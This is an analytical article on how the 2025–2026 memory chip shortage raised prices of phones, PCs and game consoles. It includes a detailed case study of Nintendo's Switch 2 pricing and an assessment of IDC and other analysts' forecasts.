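
Some companies made buyers pay more, or get less, without raising a listed price. Anyone who follows only the price of one model will miss these changes.

The simplest method is to keep the price and use cheaper parts. Wong had said that phone makers could save on cameras, processors and batteries but could not avoid the cost of storage. Realme then launched the 16 Pro at the 15 Pro's price of Rs 31,999, but with a slightly less powerful processor and a lower-resolution ultrawide camera, according to 91mobiles' *Why smartphone prices are rising in 2026*. By May, Realme had raised the price to Rs 36,999. OnePlus also made compromises on a flagship phone, which helped it limit the increase over the previous model to Rs 3,000.

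Companies also withdrew the cheapest or most expensive versions of some products. Before June, Apple had stopped selling the $599 version of the Mac mini, its small desktop computer, according to Tom's Hardware. The other versions kept their prices at the time, but the lowest price for a Mac mini rose. Microsoft dropped the 2-terabyte Xbox Series X, which had cost $799.99, and from August charged the same price for the 1-terabyte version.

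Earlier in the year, Apple had also taken the opposite approach, launching new MacBook Air and MacBook Pro models with more memory and other improvements at higher prices. Buyers who wanted the extra memory got something for their money, but people who would have been happy with the old version had to pay for the improvements too.

Discounts became smaller or ended sooner, which can raise the price people usually pay even when the list price stays the same. Two of the three price increases Xiaomi announced in April came from ending Spring Festival offers, and the company kept a 200-yuan subsidy on versions with 512 gigabytes of storage. IDC found that brands and shops in India limited their discounts in the first quarter. During China's 618 shopping festival in June, makers raised prices and cut discounts, and phone sales fell 13 percent from a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures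 that Sharma cites.

By March, Valve, an American games company, had delayed its Steam Machine console indefinitely, and its Steam Deck portable was out of stock in several regions, according to BGR. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in January that smaller device makers could not finish their products because "they are missing the memory". Shenghao Bai, an analyst at Counterpoint, expected Chinese phone makers to offer fewer models and perhaps suspend or delay some advanced ones. Such delays leave people who need a device now with fewer to choose from.

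### Working around the shortage

Manufacturers also looked for ways to use less new memory. Nikkei Asia reported in January that some were reusing chips from old stock and adding memory slots to their designs. A slot lets a company sell a device with little memory, and the buyer can add more later or move a module over from an old machine. This saves money for buyers who already own a spare module, but it only postpones an expensive purchase for everyone else.

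In June, AMD brought back the Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a 2022 gaming processor that works with DDR4 memory. Consumer Reports said AMD did this because DDR4 was cheaper than DDR5, but chip prices don't generally support that explanation. By autumn, the benchmark DDR4 chip cost more per gigabit than the DDR5 one. The revived processor makes most sense for people who can reuse the DDR4 already in their computer and avoid buying memory.

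Apple used leftover stock of an older iPhone chip in the MacBook Neo. The savings on the processor can cover some of the cost of memory, but they don't reduce the amount of memory the laptop needs. Phone makers that design some of their own chips face the same limit. Bai thought they could make their own chips for tasks such as charging and image processing, but that designing a leading processor in-house remained extremely difficult and would not make up for higher costs.

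Microsoft tried to make its consoles easier to afford without lowering the new prices. It offered interest-free payment for up to 12 months and refurbished consoles for up to $100 less than new ones. It also planned to sell used consoles through shops. A refurbished 512-gigabyte Series S with the full discount would cost about $400, the price of a new one before August.

### Memory, tariffs and other causes

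Companies had an incentive to blame memory for higher prices, because customers had heard of the shortage and it was a less awkward explanation than US tariffs or a wish for higher profits. Tariffs also raised costs, and several companies had already raised prices in 2025. But tariffs and memory costs should affect price lists differently.

US tariffs raise the cost of goods sold in the United States, while expensive memory raises costs everywhere. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft is raising Xbox console prices in the US again* (2025) reported that Microsoft's October 2025 price increase applied only in the United States, which suggests that tariffs were the cause. Microsoft's August 2026 increase was worldwide, which suggests that memory was the cause. By November 2026, a Series X cost $300 more in the United States than at its 2020 launch. Half of that increase came in 2025, before Microsoft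 blamed memory, so AI data centers don't explain the whole $300.

American tariffs cannot explain why Xiaomi, Huawei and Honor phones sold in China became more expensive, because those phones never enter the United States.

In 2025, Apple absorbed hundreds of millions of dollars in tariff costs instead of passing them on, according to Reuters. It then raised Mac and iPad prices by 15 percent or more when memory became expensive. This suggests that memory costs were not just an excuse to charge more, since Apple could have used tariffs as an excuse a year earlier.

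If memory costs drove the price increases, versions with more memory should also have gone up by more. The 1-terabyte Xbox Series S used to cost $50 more than the 512-gigabyte version, and from August it cost $100 more. Among the flagship phones launched in China in September, the versions with the most storage had the largest increases.

Other increases matched the amount of memory less closely, so memory costs alone did not set those prices. In April, Xiaomi added 200 yuan to every version of the Redmi K90 Pro Max, from 256 gigabytes of storage to 1 terabyte. In Japan, it added 20,000 yen to both the 256-gigabyte and 512-gigabyte versions of the 17T Pro. In December, it left the Pad 9 Pro Max tablet with 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 1 terabyte of storage out of the increase. Xiaomi may have found equal increases easier to explain to customers, or may already have been earning more on the larger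 versions.

Processors were a second cause of higher phone prices. Realme blamed both memory and processors, and Bai expected the most advanced processors of late 2026 to cost significantly more than the previous year's. In August, Xiaomi added the same 300 yuan to six phones, three with processors from Qualcomm and three with processors from its competitor MediaTek. Notebookcheck reasonably argued that a price rise at Qualcomm therefore can't explain the increases, but both companies could have raised prices. DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi raises flagship phone prices as memory and chip costs climb* (2026) attributed the same increases to both memory and other chips.

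In India, a weaker currency, inflation and taxes also played a part, although 91mobiles considered AI data centers the main cause. The weak yen may have contributed to the increases in Japan.

The PlayStation 5's price increase is the hardest to explain. Sony raised the price worldwide in April 2026, so US tariffs were probably not the main reason. But console makers agree on memory prices months ahead, and Rhys Elliott, an analyst at Alinea Analytics, told TechRadar that higher costs can take two to four quarters to reach them. With that delay, a PlayStation on sale in April would have contained memory priced between April and October 2025, before most of the increase in memory prices. BGR also reported that Sony had stocked up on memory early. Sony may have raised prices ahead of costs it knew were coming, or it may have wanted to earn more from its hardware regardless, and its own explanation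 is consistent with both.

The August price increase on the Xbox fits Elliott's delay better. A console sold that month would have contained memory priced between August 2025 and February 2026, when contract prices more than doubled.

HP's profit margin on PCs fell, whereas a company that used memory as a pretext for raising prices should have earned more on each device. Industry estimates that Yicai Global reported in September also put gross margins on flagship phones in China below those of the year before, even allowing for further price increases. For these companies at least, the higher prices did not fully cover the higher costs.

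## Nintendo and the Goldman Sachs notes

Sony said little about why the PlayStation became more expensive, but Nintendo said much more about the Switch 2, the portable console it launched in June 2025. Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, answers investors' questions after each set of results, so outsiders can follow the console from the jump in chip prices in late 2025 to its new shop prices in 2026.

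### Why the Switch 2 was exposed

The Switch 2 uses the same kind of low-power DRAM as a phone. Evertiq's *Rising memory prices force console makers to rethink pricing* gives TrendForce's December 2025 forecast of what memory would add to the cost of three consoles.

| Console | DRAM and storage | Memory's share of parts cost, Q3 2026 | Rise in parts cost since Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 | 12 GB, 256 GB | 23% | 15% |
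| PlayStation 5 Pro | 18 GB, 2 TB | 36% | 15% |
| Xbox Series X | 16 GB, 2 TB | 42% | 17% |

Memory makes up less of the Switch 2's cost, mostly because the console has an eighth as much storage as the other two. But Nintendo had less profit on each console to absorb a cost increase. In The Star's *Nintendo Switch 2’s strength threatened by memory 'horror show'*, a Bloomberg story from late January 2026, the games-company analyst Pelham Smithers said that a console this new was "basically sold at cost", while Sony already earned solid margins on the older PlayStation 5. Nintendo also had little room to raise the price, since $450 was already the most it had ever charged for a console. Nick McKay, an analyst at Freedom Capital Markets, warned that the company might regret going above $500.

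Nintendo had set a low price in Japan to attract buyers. The Switch 2 cost 49,980 yen there including tax, or about $303 before tax at 150 yen to the dollar, a third less than in the United States. Nintendo pays for most of its components in dollars, so Furukawa told investors that strong sales in Japan would reduce profit, according to Nintendo's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026* (2026). About 28 percent of the Switch 2s that Nintendo shipped by the end of March 2026 went to Japan.

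Because of the small storage, many people who buy large games also need an extra memory card. A 256-gigabyte card cost $89.99 on Amazon in December 2025. Smithers estimated that the storage needed for some other publishers' games effectively added $20 to their price.

### The shares fell before the profits did

The price of the 12-gigabyte DRAM modules in the Switch 2 rose 41 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and the price of its flash memory rose almost 8 percent. Savov and French reported these TrendForce figures for Bloomberg on December 10 in *Nintendo sheds US$14 bil value after chip squeeze fears grow*. By then, Nintendo's shares had fallen on seven of the month's first eight trading days, and the company had lost about $14 billion in market value.

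The 41 percent was probably an increase in the market price, although Savov and French describe it as an increase in what Nintendo has to pay. Nintendo may have paid much less. Furukawa told Kyoto Shimbun in January that Nintendo bought memory under medium- to long-term plans and that there was "no immediate impact on earnings", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo Switch 2 faces a price increase in 2026, research firm predicts* (2026). In February he said that memory had not significantly affected the console's profitability in that quarter.

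Investors were also worried about sales. Around Black Friday, shops took $50 off a bundle of the Switch 2 and the game *Mario Kart World*, which Smithers thought surprisingly early for such a new console. Bloomberg's *US Game Console Sales Crater in Worst November in Two Decades* (2025) reported that American spending on consoles fell 27 percent in November and that the PlayStation 5 outsold the Switch 2. In December, Nintendo's shares had their worst month since 2008. When better US sales figures came out on January 23, the shares jumped 6.6 percent, as Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Jump After Switch 2 US Data Eases Slowdown Fears* (2026) reported, although memory was no cheaper.

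Nintendo reported on February 3 that profit had risen 23 percent, less than investors expected. Bloomberg's *Nintendo’s Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026) cited US tariffs and the larger share of sales in Japan. On February 4 the shares fell again, by as much as 11 percent, their biggest drop in 18 months, according to Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026).

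Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026) attributes the fall in its gross margin, from 59 to 37 percent over the nine months to December, to a shift toward hardware rather than to chip prices. Hardware grew from 46 to 70 percent of sales in its games business, and consoles have much lower margins than games. Furukawa expected no significant effect from memory prices before April, which he credited to long-term talks with suppliers. He did not expect an immediate effect after April either, because Nintendo had stock on hand and more consoles already in production. To the extent that memory prices caused the February fall, investors were reacting to costs Nintendo had not yet paid.

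Investors were also expecting a lot of damage. In May, Nintendo estimated the combined effect of component prices and tariffs at about 100 billion yen, or roughly $670 million, for the year to March 2027. Its shares had lost 21 times as much, $14 billion, in early December. Investors must have feared several bad years, or that a higher price would put people off the console and its games.

### What Goldman Sachs said

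According to news reports, the American investment bank Goldman Sachs named Nintendo among the companies hit by higher memory prices. Goldman also called the fall in Nintendo's shares excessive. On February 2, 2026, the day before Nintendo's results, it kept its recommendation to buy the shares but cut its target price from 16,000 to 14,200 yen.

Nintendo's place on a list of companies hurt by memory prices was compatible with Goldman's advice to buy its shares. Goldman thought the shares were worth 11 percent less than before, but their price had already fallen much further. They had started the year at around 10,600 yen, and even the lower target was a third above that.

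Clients who did so lost money, at least at first. On May 11 the shares closed at 7,020 yen, less than half of Goldman's target, according to CNBC's *Nintendo plunges 8% after Switch 2 price hike and weak sales forecast*. Banks usually set such targets for about a year ahead, so the shares still had time to reach it. Nintendo's profit forecast supports Goldman's argument better than the share price does. In May, the company forecast a 2.7 percent rise in operating profit for the year to March 2027, even with the extra 100 billion yen of costs.

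Goldman's rating was a judgment about Nintendo's shares, not a forecast of the Switch 2's retail price. A bank may favor a company's shares partly because it expects the company to raise its prices.

### Three estimates of the cost

Analysts estimated the effect on the Switch 2 in three ways. TrendForce forecast the cost of parts, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated how much the price would need to rise, and a securities firm estimated the profit or loss on each console. The results are close when converted into dollars per console.

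| Estimate | Extra cost per console |
|---|---|
| TrendForce, December 2025: parts cost rises 15%, with memory at 21–23% of the total | About $60 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, January 2026: price must rise 15% to offset memory | About $67 |
| A securities firm, February 2026: memory rises from $46 to $120, and a $23 margin becomes a $35–50 loss | $74 |

The first figure is calculated from TrendForce's numbers. If the Switch 2's other parts stayed the same price, those numbers imply that memory started at about 11 percent of the parts cost and became 2.3 times as expensive. If that 11 percent was the $46 in the last row, all the parts together cost about $400, and 15 percent of that is $60.

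The $23 margin reached English-speaking readers through Notebookcheck's *Nintendo could lose up to $50 per Switch 2 sale*, which relied on Nintendo Patents Watch, a Bluesky account that had passed on Japanese press reports. The article credited the estimate to "USB Securities", probably a misprint for UBS Securities. The figures are roughly consistent, since a $74 increase would turn a $23 profit into a $51 loss. A loss of only $35 would require about $16 of savings elsewhere.

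Nintendo's own forecast suggests a smaller increase. Spread over the 16.5 million Switch 2s Nintendo expected to sell in the year, 100 billion yen is about $40 per console, including tariffs. Some difference is natural, because the $120 estimate was for the end of 2026, while Nintendo's figure covers a whole year that began with cheaper stock.

But market prices had risen further than any of the three estimates assumed. Xiaomi's president said in April that memory had become almost four times as expensive in a year. That increase would have raised the cost of the Switch 2's memory from $46 to about $180. Nintendo was therefore probably paying far less than the market price. Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at Toyo Securities, had expected this because Nintendo had long-term contracts with suppliers such as SK Hynix.

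The predicted loss of $35–50 was never properly tested, because it was based on Nintendo keeping its price unchanged. In May, after deciding to raise the price, Furukawa said that the Switch 2 would probably be about as profitable as the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen* (2026).

TrendForce's forecasts for the other consoles look too low. By the same arithmetic, memory for the Xbox would have become only 1.5 times as expensive by the third quarter of 2026, but Microsoft reported in June that it had become more than 2.5 times as expensive. Both figures could be right only if the console's other parts had become much cheaper.

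### The price increase of May 2026

Nintendo announced the new prices on May 8 in a notice that Gematsu reproduced in *Switch 2, Switch, and Nintendo Switch Online price increases announced* (2026). Only the prices in Japan and Europe include tax.

| Market | Old price | New price | Rise | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 49,980 yen | 59,980 yen | 20% | May 25 |
| United States | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | September 1 |
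| Canada | C$629.99 | C$679.99 | 8% | September 1 |
| Europe | €469.99 | €499.99 | 6% | September 1 |

The average price rise is about 13 percent, or about $48 before tax. This average is weighted by Nintendo's shipments to each region in the console's first ten months, and it uses the US price for all of the Americas. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 15 percent was a good estimate, though no individual market had a rise of that size.

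For some American buyers, the difference was larger than $50. Those who found the Black Friday discount paid about $450 for the console and *Mario Kart World*. From September, the console alone cost $500, which Game Informer's *The Switch 2 Is Getting A Price Increase* (2026) noted was the bundle's regular price before Nintendo stopped making it in December. Niko Partners, a games research firm, had predicted in January that Nintendo would raise the console's price worldwide in 2026, or might stop selling the $450 version and keep only a bundle at $499 or more.

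In the notice, Nintendo blamed only "changes in market conditions". Furukawa was more specific with investors, naming memory and other components, exchange rates and the price of oil, according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M*. He said that no single factor had decided the matter. The decision depended on how long the higher costs would last. Nintendo wants as many people as possible to own the console so that it can sell them games, and it could have kept the old price through a short spike. It expected the higher costs to continue, so it decided to pass on "a portion" of them.

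That description seems fair. If all 16.5 million consoles sold at the new prices, the increases would bring in roughly 120 billion yen, slightly more than the extra costs. But the American and European prices applied for only seven months of the financial year, and shops may keep some of the money, so the real amount is probably below 100 billion yen.

The Switch 2 is useful evidence of how quickly memory costs affected retail prices. Nintendo had stock, long-term contracts and a strong reason to keep its console cheap, but it still raised the price in Japan within six months of the December alarm and in the United States within nine. The console's specification stayed the same, so the increase can't be the result of buyers choosing better models, as it can be for HP's PCs. But the size of the increase is a poor guide to price changes for other devices, because companies that sell only routers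 or cheap TVs have no games business to make up for thin margins, and many had no long-term contracts.

### Memory, tariffs and the yen

US tariffs cost Nintendo money from the day the Switch 2 went on sale. In August 2025 it raised American prices for the original Switch by $30 to $50, but it kept the new console at $450 and paid most of the tariffs itself. The US government later refunded some of them, and Nintendo recorded about $300 million of refunds between April and June 2026, according to its *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026) of August 6. That is about $45 for each Switch 2 it had shipped to the Americas by March, although the refunds probably covered other products too.

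So tariffs may have cost Nintendo nearly as much per American console as the $50 it later added to the price. But they don't explain the timing. Nintendo paid the tariffs for more than a year without raising the Switch 2's price, and it went ahead with the September increase after the refunds had arrived, by which time memory costs had risen.

The weak yen was a large part of the reason for the increase in Japan, where the price rose most. Nintendo assumed a rate of 140 yen to the dollar when planning the console's first year (Nintendo, 2025), but the rate averaged 159 between April and June 2026. At the old Japanese price, each console was worth $325 before tax at 140 yen to the dollar and $285 at 159. The price increase added $57, of which $40 only made up for the yen's fall. However, Nintendo's planning rate was cautious. The actual rate averaged 151 yen during the console's first financial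 year, and the yen's fall from that level accounts for about $16 of the $57.

Nintendo's other price increases in Japan at the same time support this explanation. The original Switch has less memory than the Switch 2, but the price of its standard model rose by 11,002 yen, or 33 percent, and that of the cheaper Switch Lite by 36 percent. Older types of memory had also become very expensive, so chip prices could explain part of those increases. Chip prices are a poor explanation for the increase in Nintendo's online subscription from 2,400 to 3,000 yen a year, which Nintendo said would bring it into line with prices elsewhere. Nintendo did not raise the price of the multi-language Switch 2 sold in its Japanese online store.

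The European price increase best shows the effect of component costs, because US tariffs don't apply there and the euro had risen against both the yen and the dollar. It was also the smallest increase, at €30 with tax, or about $29 without it. By this rough measure, memory and other parts account for more than half of the American increase and about half of the Japanese one. Nintendo may also have charged what it thought each market would accept. Furukawa said only that market conditions had affected each region to a different degree.

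The weak yen helped Nintendo as a whole. The company makes more than three-quarters of its sales abroad, and exchange rates added about 22 billion yen to its operating profit between April and June.

### Sales after the increase

Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026) of May 8 forecast sales of 16.5 million Switch 2s in the year to March 2027, down from 19.86 million the year before. Investors disliked the forecast, and the shares fell 8.4 percent the next trading day. The Next Web's *Nintendo shares fall 7%*, published during that day's trading, also blamed a thin list of upcoming games. Serkan Toto, who runs the consultancy Kantan Games, thought Nintendo was being cautious as usual and that people would get used to the price. Kazunori Ito of Morningstar expected sales of 19 million.

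| Quarter | Switch 2 shipments | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (launch) | 5.82 million | |
| July–September 2025 | 4.54 million | |
| October–December 2025 | 7.01 million | |
| January–March 2026 | 2.49 million | |
| April–June 2026 | 3.82 million | –34% |
| July–September 2026 | 2.67 million | –41% |

The last figure comes from *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year* (Theriault, 2026). News reports such as *Switch 2 sales fell by almost 40 percent after Nintendo increased prices* (Moon, 2026) linked the decline to the price increase. The figure of almost 40 percent seems to refer to the six months from April, when shipments fell 37 percent. But the new American and European prices applied for only one of those months, and the year-earlier figures include the launch, when the most eager buyers bought their consoles. In Japan, where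 the price rose first and most steeply, Nintendo described sales to consumers through June as "solid".

Customers outside Japan also had almost four months' notice, so some probably bought in July or August to save money. That would have raised sales before September and lowered them afterward.

Operating profit for the six months rose 49 percent to 216.5 billion yen, according to Quartr's *Nintendo Co. (7974) investor relations material*. About 48 billion yen of that came from the tariff refund, but profit would have grown without it, helped by games and income from a *Super Mario* film. In the July–September quarter, operating profit fell 16 percent to 73.9 billion yen. Revenue for the quarter was 448 billion yen, below the 481 billion analysts had expected, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

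Nintendo kept its forecast of 16.5 million consoles. To reach it, the company has to ship about 10 million between October and March, 5 percent more than in the same months a year earlier, when the console was cheaper. To reach Ito's figure of 19 million, it would have to ship 32 percent more than a year earlier.

In early November, Nintendo said that it had secured enough memory and was not planning another price increase, according to My Nintendo News' *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase* (2026). A few days later, Furukawa told investors that Nintendo would try to absorb a moderate rise in costs but would have to consider new prices if a lasting rise made healthy profits difficult, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo "bearing" Switch 2 manufacturing costs to avoid price hikes*. He had given much the same reason for the increase in May.

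## Analysts' forecasts and how they fared

In January 2026, newspapers turned to investment banks and to research firms such as IDC and TrendForce for forecasts of how the shortage would affect whole markets. Most of the early forecasts for 2026 were too low, both for the rise in device prices and for the drop in shipments.

### How analysts make forecasts

IDC tracks how many phones and PCs each company ships. Its analysts talk to device makers, suppliers and distributors, and combine what they learn with surveys and the firm's own models. To forecast sales in a shortage, an analyst has to estimate how far memory prices will rise, how much of the increase device makers will pass on, and how many buyers will then put off a purchase. The price elasticity of demand measures that last response. If it is 0.8, a 10 percent price rise cuts sales by 8 percent. The analyst also has to guess how many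 chips device makers can get, since that limits how many devices they can build. IDC's press releases give the results but not the elasticity used, so outsiders can't check each step.

IDC sells detailed figures and advice to companies that make or use devices, while bank analysts write mainly for investors. A research firm's free public forecasts also advertise its paid service, so the firm has some reason to make them dramatic. In February, IDC's Francisco Jeronimo called the shortage "a tsunami-like shock" in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026). Despite that wording, the price rise IDC forecast that day was only half of what it now expects for the year.

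### Price forecasts

Around the turn of the year, Daniel Kim of the bank Macquarie estimated that consumer electronics prices could rise 10 to 20 percent in 2026. CW Chung of the Japanese bank Nomura expected a rise of about 5 percent if some companies found savings elsewhere, according to Jacobs in *AI hardware demand could push consumer tech prices up 20% in 2026*.

Kim's range was more accurate. The increases on Macs and the PlayStation 5 fell within it, as did the average increase on the Switch 2, while those on the Xbox were larger. The makers of these products all raised prices, so the increases are weak evidence about the average device. For phones overall, *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites Counterpoint for a rise in retail prices of 15 percent worldwide and 21 percent in India in 2026. The AI model Claude wrote that compilation, so the figures are secondhand,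 but they are consistent with the price lists.

Chung's forecast depended on savings that were too small to matter once memory prices had quadrupled. In December 2025, IDC put memory at 15 to 20 percent of the parts cost of a mid-range phone. At that share, quadrupling the price of memory raises the total parts cost by 45 to 60 percent. To offset that, a maker would have to spend 53 to 75 percent less on the screen, processor, cameras and all other parts, some of which were also getting more expensive.

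IDC offered a moderate and a pessimistic scenario that December but kept its official forecast because the situation was still changing. The last column below gives its estimate a year later, when only the final quarter of 2026 had yet to be counted.

| 2026 compared with 2025 | Official forecast, November 2025 | Moderate scenario | Pessimistic scenario | Estimate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
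| Phone shipments | –0.9% | –2.9% | –5.2% | –14.0% |
| Average phone price | About +2% | +3–5% | +6–8% | +28.7% |
| PC shipments | –2.4% | –4.9% | –8.9% | –13.9% |

The official price forecast was $465, 2 percent above the 2025 average of about $455 that IDC's later figures imply. By late February, IDC had acknowledged in *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) that the outlook was worse than its most pessimistic scenario.

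Of the figures in the table, the scenarios were furthest off on the average phone price. But part of the rise in that average came from the loss of cheap phones. If Counterpoint's 15 percent figure is right, ordinary price increases explain only about half of the rise.

### Shipment forecasts

IDC changed its phone forecast four times in a year.

| Date of IDC forecast | Phone shipments, 2026 | Average phone price, 2026 | Phone shipments, 2027 |
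|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2025 | –0.9% | $465 | |
| February 26, 2026 | –12.9% | $523 | +1.9% |
| May 26, 2026 | –13.9% | $550 | –1.1% |
| August 26, 2026 | –16.7% | $581 | About –3% |
| December 2, 2026 | –14.0% | $586 | –12.6% |

IDC published the earlier figures in a series of releases that includes *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025) and *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The December 2026 figures appear in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan K, 2026). The August figure for 2027 is calculated from the 72 million phones that IDC has since removed from that forecast, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

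The first forecast in the table had little to do with memory. IDC expected Apple to move its next standard iPhone from the fall of 2026 to early 2027, which would cut Apple's shipments by 4.2 percent, or about 10 million phones. It expected the whole market to shrink by about 11 million, so it thought the shortage would do little more than stop other brands from growing.

Almost all of the correction came in February, after the January contract negotiations had shown how fast memory prices were rising. Later revisions for 2026 were smaller and only partly due to memory. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) also cited the war between the United States and Iran, which had raised oil and transport costs.

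In December, IDC raised its 2026 shipment forecast by about 34 million phones, the first increase since the shortage began, and made its large cut to the 2027 forecast. The two changes may be connected. In October, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that some makers had increased their production plans because they expected parts to be scarcer the next year. Phones built early add to 2026 shipments and reduce the number needed in 2027.

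### What the forecasters got wrong

IDC's largest error for 2026 was in its price forecast. Between February and December, it raised its forecast for growth in the average phone price from 14 to 28.7 percent, but lowered its shipment forecast by only about one more percentage point. Memory became more expensive than IDC had assumed, and makers passed on more of the increase. In August, IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) said prices were "rising faster than we expected". Buyers seem to have tolerated these prices better than the February forecast implied, partly because interest-free installment plans are common in countries where people buy expensive phones.

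The worst assumption in IDC's forecast for 2027 was about how long the shortage would last. In February, IDC expected memory prices to stabilize by the middle of 2027 and phone sales to start recovering that year. It now expects no real relief before the second half of 2028, and its forecast for 2027 phone sales is about 170 million lower than it was in February. IDC also expects the major brands to raise prices by another 10 to 30 percent, bringing the average price of a phone to $682 in 2027.

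Analysts underestimated prices and revised their price forecasts only upward. Their errors on shipments were more mixed. IDC overestimated Android phone shipments but underestimated Apple's. It reduced the decline it expected in Apple's 2026 shipments from 8.1 percent to 5.2 percent in May and to 1.3 percent in August.

IDC's short-term forecasts tended to be too pessimistic, while its annual forecasts were too optimistic. In February, IDC expected first-quarter phone shipments to fall 6.8 percent, but they fell 4.1 percent, according to *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026). In August, it expected a fall of 27.2 percent for the second half of the year. Shipments fell 22 percent in the third quarter, and the December forecast implies a fall of about 21 percent for the half. The declines were probably smaller than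 forecast because makers kept rushing phones out before the next increase in parts costs.

IDC also cut its PC forecast. In February, it predicted that shipments would fall 11.3 percent in 2026, while MacTech's *IDC cuts 2026 PC outlook* (2026) reported that IDC still expected the market's value to grow by 1.6 percent. Together, those figures imply that the average PC price would rise about 15 percent, roughly twice the increase in IDC's pessimistic scenario two months before. IDC then thought PC shipments would level off in 2027. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that IDC now expects them to fall another 11.2 percent to 227 million, the lowest total since 2005.

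TrendForce also underestimated how far PC shipments would fall. By late January it had revised its forecast for the 2026 decline in notebook shipments from 5.4 percent to 9.4 percent, but IDC now expects a 13.9 percent decline for notebooks and desktops combined. Its forecast that TV supply would shrink by almost 1 percent is harder to judge, because brands' stockpiling lifted shipments early in the year.

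Forecasters still disagree about 2027. Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall 13.9 percent in 2026, almost the same as IDC does, but only 6 percent in 2027, according to The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor price surge* (2026). GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026) calculates that this would leave about 81 phones shipped in 2027 for every 100 in 2025. IDC's figures would leave 75. Neither number deserves much confidence, given how inaccurate the early forecasts for 2026 were.

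### The cheapest phones

Forecasters correctly predicted that cheap phones would be affected most, but they underestimated how much. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025. Until December, IDC expected them to ship 285 million in 2027, but it now expects about 180 million.

That is a loss of 353 million cheap phones in two years, more than the 314 million IDC expects the whole market to lose. Shipments of phones above $200 would therefore grow by about 39 million, or 5 percent. Some of that growth will come from existing models whose prices rise past $200, such as from $190 to $220.

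Phones below $100 are disappearing fastest. Makers shipped about 173 million of them in 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 shipments were down almost 60 percent from a year earlier. IDC says memory by then made up more than 65 percent of the parts cost of a cheap phone. Counterpoint puts the share at 54 percent, but either way, makers can save little by cutting other parts. To keep selling phones below $200, Chinese brands repackaged older models or went back to phones without 5G.

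The loss falls mainly on poorer countries. Phones under $150 made up nearly 60 percent of shipments in Africa, according to IDC's February analysis, and about 30 percent in India. For 2027, IDC expects shipments to fall 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa but only 4.5 percent in Western Europe (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026).

IDC predicted in February that many people would keep their old phone, buy a used one or go back to a basic phone without apps. Used phones have become more expensive too, because traders want the memory inside them. According to a Chinese newspaper cited by The Korea Daily, dealers who paid around 20 yuan (about $3) for an old phone in 2025 were paying 200 yuan by March 2026.

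The disappearance of cheap phones also explains much of the rise in the average price. If phones below $200 sold for an average of $130 in 2025, the others must have averaged about $690 to produce the overall average of $455. With those two prices unchanged, the shipments IDC expects in 2027 would still raise the overall average to about $585. On this estimate, the shift away from cheap phones accounts for $130 of the $227 increase that IDC forecasts between 2025 and 2027. The true share is probably smaller, because the calculation counts a phone whose price rises past $200 as part of that shift rather than as a price increase. But Apple's first folding phone, which IDC expected to sell for more than $2,550, raises the average for reasons unrelated to memory.

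Someone who buys the same $700 phone as before faces a smaller price increase than the average, while someone whose $90 phone is no longer on sale may face a much larger one.

### What a fall in shipments means

IDC counts a phone as shipped when it leaves the maker for a distributor or shop, whether or not a customer has bought it. Shipments can fall because buyers refuse to pay more, because makers cannot get chips, or because shops and shoppers stocked up earlier. News reports in 2026 often gave only the total, so readers could not tell from it which of these had caused a fall.

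Early buying should raise shipments at first and lower them later. Shipments partly followed this pattern. Phone and PC makers shipped more than IDC had expected at the end of 2025, and PC makers did so again in the first quarter of 2026. Apple's shipments rose 14.9 percent in the second quarter, partly because customers feared a price increase. But early buying cannot explain why phone shipments fell 22 percent in the third quarter, long after the first rush, or why IDC expects two years of decline.

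If makers lacked chips, shops would run out of phones, and companies with secure supplies would take customers from those without. Samsung and Apple, which had secured memory early, both grew in the second quarter while Xiaomi shrank. This is some evidence of a chip shortage, but higher prices could also help explain the difference, because Samsung and Apple sell more expensive phones, whose price depends less on memory and whose buyers can more easily afford an increase.

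The best evidence that buyers were refusing to buy comes from retail sales and unsold stock, which a chip shortage alone would not produce. During China's Double 11 shopping festival in the autumn of 2026, phone sales to consumers were down 22 percent from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Samsung was cutting production because unsold flagship phones had piled up, according to a TrendForce analysis that Baburajan K cites.

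Huawei kept its prices steady in China in the second quarter while its Android competitors raised theirs, and its worldwide shipments grew 19.9 percent. Chinese buyers evidently still wanted phones at the old prices. Huawei also had loyal customers at home, ran promotions and added cheaper models, so its prices explain only part of the growth. It raised its prices in September, which will show how many of those customers stay.

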